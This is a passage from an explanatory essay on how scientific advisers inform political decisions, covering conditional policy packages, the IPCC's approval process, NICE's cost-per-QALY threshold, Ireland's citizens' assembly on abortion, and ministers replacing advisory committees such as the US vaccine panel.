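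Advice based on a single "if" may still favour one side, so Carrier wants advisers to draw up several *policy packages* that combine the same facts with different goals. For a dangerous new virus, one package might put public health first, another the economy and another individual liberty. Each should have consistent values, reliable facts, measures that could work and an honest account of side effects. Politicians would then choose between them. Carrier hopes that people who see their own values in a package will be more likely to trust the advisers.

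Germany's Radiation Protection Commission, which left the question of lower mobile-phone limits to politicians in 2001, shows what would change. On Carrier's approach, it could have written two conditional recommendations:

- If the state should act only on positive evidence of harm, the present limits can stay.
- If the state should also guard against harm that is plausible but unproven, ministers should lower the limits, and the commission can estimate what various lower limits would cost.

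In both versions, the commission would have left the political decision to ministers, but the second would have given them more information. Switzerland had already chosen precaution, and since 2000 its limits for phone masts near homes have been roughly ten times stricter than the international guidelines, measured by field strength.

Scientists may also tell politicians that their goals conflict. Carrier's example is a country that wants both to meet the Paris climate targets and to keep burning fossil fuels as it does now. He also accepts that scientists may campaign as citizens, as some did against the pesticide DDT, provided they don't call their campaigning scientific advice.

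The main weakness is that advisers can state a general principle, such as "missing a hazard is worse than a false alarm", but a minister can't rule on each borderline slide of a rat's liver. Carrier answers that advisers can label the principle behind such choices. This is probably enough if everyone in the laboratory applies the principle in the same way. Advisers also decide how many packages to write and which goals deserve one, and a government in a hurry may read only the first.

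### The IPCC's rule and maps of pathways

The IPCC requires its reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Researchers write the reports, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. The researchers can refuse any wording that contradicts their findings.

The rule works best when governments supply the "if". At the Paris conference in 2015, they asked the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C. The panel answered in 2018 that in scenarios that limit warming to about that level, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. This is a conditional forecast, not a recommendation. Campaigners then repeated the number without the condition, which is what Pielke complained about.

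Governments approve the summary line by line, so they can't easily disown it later, but they can also remove things they dislike. In 2014, delegates cut figures from a summary because they grouped countries' emissions by national income, which some governments feared would affect how negotiators shared out the burden. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

The rule also leaves authors with judgements to make about evidence. Carrier cites the philosopher Stephen John, who pointed out that a report limited to well-established, peer-reviewed work will leave out some important data. For example, in 2007 the IPCC forecast that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century, but excluded any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists understood it too poorly. An engineer planning a sea wall might have preferred a less certain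 figure that included faster ice flow.

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who helped lead the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a fuller version of this approach in *Cartography of Pathways* (2015). They thought scientists should work like mapmakers, showing several routes, each with its own goals, methods and side effects, and leave the choice to politicians. They expected politicians to revise their goals after seeing what the routes involve, whereas some advisers take a goal as given. A politician may want to limit warming to 2°C, for example, until they learn how much farmland the plan would take from food crops.

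The 2014 report contains a good example of such a map. It compares the cost of keeping warming to about 2°C with every technology available and with some of them restricted. In the middle estimate, doing without carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide and burying it) raised the cost by 138%. Limiting the use of crops for energy raised it by 64%, and phasing out nuclear power by 7%. Voters who dislike nuclear power or distrust carbon capture could therefore see how much giving up each one would add to the cost.

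The map's accuracy depended on the models used to draw it. Many routes relied on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, with methods nobody had used on anything like that scale. The climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called this a gamble in 2016. The models also underestimated how fast the price of solar power would fall. A politician who chose a route because it looked affordable was relying on the modellers' guesses, probably without knowing how many there were.

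### A price for a year of healthy life

England uses an explicit number to weigh health gains against spending. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for, and it measures their benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, so two extra years at 40% of perfect health count as 0.8. Until 2026, NICE normally accepted a medicine if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY it added, compared with existing care.

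Several groups supply the weights in this system. NICE (2025) explains that thousands of members of the public judge how good or bad different states of health would be, and analysts turn their answers into the percentages. NICE's board chose the price per QALY. Its first chairman, Michael Rawlins, acknowledged in 2004 that the figure had no empirical basis. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE can accept a higher price of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it hard to develop and test drugs for so few patients. Patients with common diseases might object that a year of their lives is valued at a tenth as much.

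In December 2025 the government announced that it would raise the standard range to £25,000–£35,000. According to NICE, no government had changed the figure in the institute's 26 years. Ministers first had to give themselves the power to do so, and the Department of Health and Social Care published regulations that took effect on 24 March (DHSC, 2026). The new range is now in force. NICE was already recommending about 70 treatments a year and expects to approve three to five more.

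DHSC's *Impact assessment* justifies taking the power by arguing that the threshold decision needs "democratic control and accountability", because governments have to balance health against their other objectives. NICE's chief executive agreed that the government should decide how much to spend in a health service funded by taxes. But the Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* reports that 53% of consultation respondents opposed applying the new power to all NICE guidance that makes recommendations on health spending, often because they feared political interference. It also reports that 76% disagreed with dropping the duty to consult on changes that ministers order.

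The department is right that a price for health is a value judgement and that elected ministers may make it. But the threshold also depends on how much health the NHS would get from spending the money on something else, which is a question of fact. The department's own impact assessments use £15,000 per QALY for this. Suppose a new drug costs £26,400 more than existing care and adds 0.8 QALYs, or £33,000 per QALY. NICE would normally have rejected it under the old range and can accept it under the new one. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would produce 1.76 QALYs elsewhere, so patients as a whole would lose almost one QALY.

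Ministers could still defend the drug because they valued something besides health. The new threshold was part of a trade deal with the United States that spared Britain's medicines from tariffs. Bangor University's *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%* (2026) criticises ministers for giving in to American pressure and expects less money for other treatments and prevention. According to BMJ Group, the government also promised in the deal to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% of national income to at least 0.6% by 2036, and to cut the share of sales revenue that companies pay back from 23% to 14.5%.

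Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York who used to sit on a NICE committee, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that by 2033 the deal will have caused more excess deaths than Covid. The government disputes the calculation and says the money won't come from essential front-line services. That is hard to reconcile with NICE's position that recommending any treatment takes money from other care. Ministers could avoid this by adding money to the health budget, but then taxpayers or other public services would bear the cost.

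The forecasts of deaths deserve some caution, however. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* examines one estimate, which assumes that the NHS prevents a death for every £153,000 it spends. The paper objects that this figure is an average from statistical models and that nobody will be able to identify the patients who died. The same is true of the lives that a speed limit saves, so this is a reason to give a range, not to ignore the deaths. Ministers could have openly accepted some loss of health for the sake of trade. Instead they denied the loss, which made a value judgement look like a dispute about modelling.

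### Ireland's citizens' assembly

From 1983 the Irish constitution gave "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out almost all abortions. Irish politicians had avoided the subject for years, and in 2016 they passed it to a citizens' assembly. A polling company chose its 99 members from the public to match the population by age, sex, class and region, and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, chaired it.

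The members met over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Doctors explained fetal development and the risks of pregnancy, lawyers explained what the constitution allowed, and ethicists gave opposing views of the moral status of the fetus. Members also heard from campaigners on both sides and listened to recordings of women describing their own pregnancies. They discussed all this in small groups and then voted in secret.

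| Question | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Stop keeping the constitutional ban in full | 87% |
| Let parliament decide the law on abortion | 57% |
| Allow abortion if the fetus has a fatal abnormality | 89% |
| Allow abortion for social or economic reasons | 72% |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reason | 64% |

Among members who wanted abortion allowed for any reason, 48% chose a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy and 44% chose 22. They had all heard the same embryology, so the split is what one would expect if they disagreed about how to weigh competing values.

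A parliamentary committee then considered the proposals over the autumn of 2017. It accepted abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks but rejected some of the assembly's wider grounds for later abortions. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters voted to remove the ban, on a turnout of 64%. Abortion up to 12 weeks became legal in January 2019.

The assembly's 64% and the voters' 66% are close, although the questions were different. Opponents of abortion complained that the choice of speakers favoured the other side, and whoever chooses the speakers does have a good deal of power. But if the members had been badly misled by the choice of speakers, we might expect voters who never heard those speakers to have been less liberal than they were.

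It is less clear that the assembly persuaded many people. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly probably did more to show nervous politicians that a liberal law could win. The experts supplied facts and were not asked to decide how much an embryo matters.

Other assemblies have had less influence. In France, a convention of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland held another assembly, on gender equality, and in March 2024 the government put its own versions of two of the proposals to a referendum. Voters rejected both by more than two to one.

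### When politicians replace the advisers

All these arrangements depend on politicians not interfering with the facts. In October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, the psychiatrist who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt had argued publicly that alcohol did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and had criticised ministers for putting cannabis in a stricter legal class against the council's advice. Johnson said Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

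In Pielke's terms, Johnson accused Nutt, an arbiter, of acting as an advocate. Johnson had a point about the legal class of cannabis, because ministers may weigh harms against other things, such as how people might interpret a softer law. But comparing the harms was Nutt's job. Several other members of the council resigned, and Nutt set up the independent committee that later published the British ranking of drug harms.

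The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., went much further in June 2025. He dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and chose replacements. Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, said that the old committee had persistent conflicts of interest and approved almost every vaccine put before it. He argued that only replacing the whole committee would restore public trust.

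Conflicts of interest are a good reason to look closely at any committee. They were a serious problem on this committee in 2000, when over 40% of members reported some financial tie to vaccine makers, but researchers who checked the disclosures found that the share had fallen to about 5% by 2024. Few vaccines that reach the committee fail, because regulators have already rejected the worst.

Under Kennedy, the new members voted to weaken the recommendations on Covid-19 vaccines and on vaccinating every newborn against hepatitis B. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. The government pointed out that other rich countries, such as Denmark, recommend fewer. Critics answered that Denmark tests nearly all pregnant women for hepatitis B and gives everyone free health care, so the same schedule might protect American children less well.

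Vaccinating every newborn against hepatitis B protects the few whose mothers' infections doctors have missed, but it also means giving a dose to millions of babies who are at very little risk. Britain waits until eight weeks unless a baby is known to be at risk, and an official who cares a great deal about parental choice could reasonably prefer that. But replacing the committee's members made a change in how officials weighed these concerns look like a change in the evidence. The CDC doesn't have to follow the committee's advice, so Kennedy's department could have kept the members, rejected their recommendation and defended the decision as its own.

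The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the law that requires such committees to be balanced, the same law that the Energy Department broke with its Climate Working Group. Murphy suspended 13 of the committee's 15 members, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026). He also set aside the committee's votes and blocked the January cuts.

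The government appealed only against the suspension of the members. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) asked for a quick hearing and complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that at the hearing on 6 October the lawyers said Kennedy couldn't appoint anyone new without risking another block. The medical groups replied that the suspension protected public health. The chief judge, David Barron, doubted that Murphy had explained why the law allowed him to suspend the members.

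The government reasonably argues that someone accountable to voters should choose the advisers. Judges are badly placed to pick vaccine experts, and the committee had cancelled two meetings since the ruling. But the law limits whom the health secretary can choose, and Murphy found several of the members "distinctly unqualified". A secretary who weighs the competing values differently can look for qualified people who agree.

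Kennedy has also changed other panels. The US Preventive Services Task Force decides which screening tests and other preventive care American insurers must cover in full. In June 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed his authority over it, and Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (Roy, 2026) reports that he later removed its chair and vice chair. In September 2026 he named eight new members to the 16-seat panel, which hadn't met for a year. The article quotes Willie Underwood, president of the American Medical Association, who called the choice "a significant departure" from the panel's usual membership and wanted to keep a strong voice for family doctors. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reports that the National Vaccine Advisory Committee last met in 2024 and that Kennedy was looking for new members in August 2026.

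Doctors and state governments have responded by setting up their own advisers. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a separate vaccine schedule, and several Democratic-led states have formed alliances to issue joint recommendations. Parents in those states can still get advice from specialists, but a parent who distrusts Democrats now has a political reason to ignore it.
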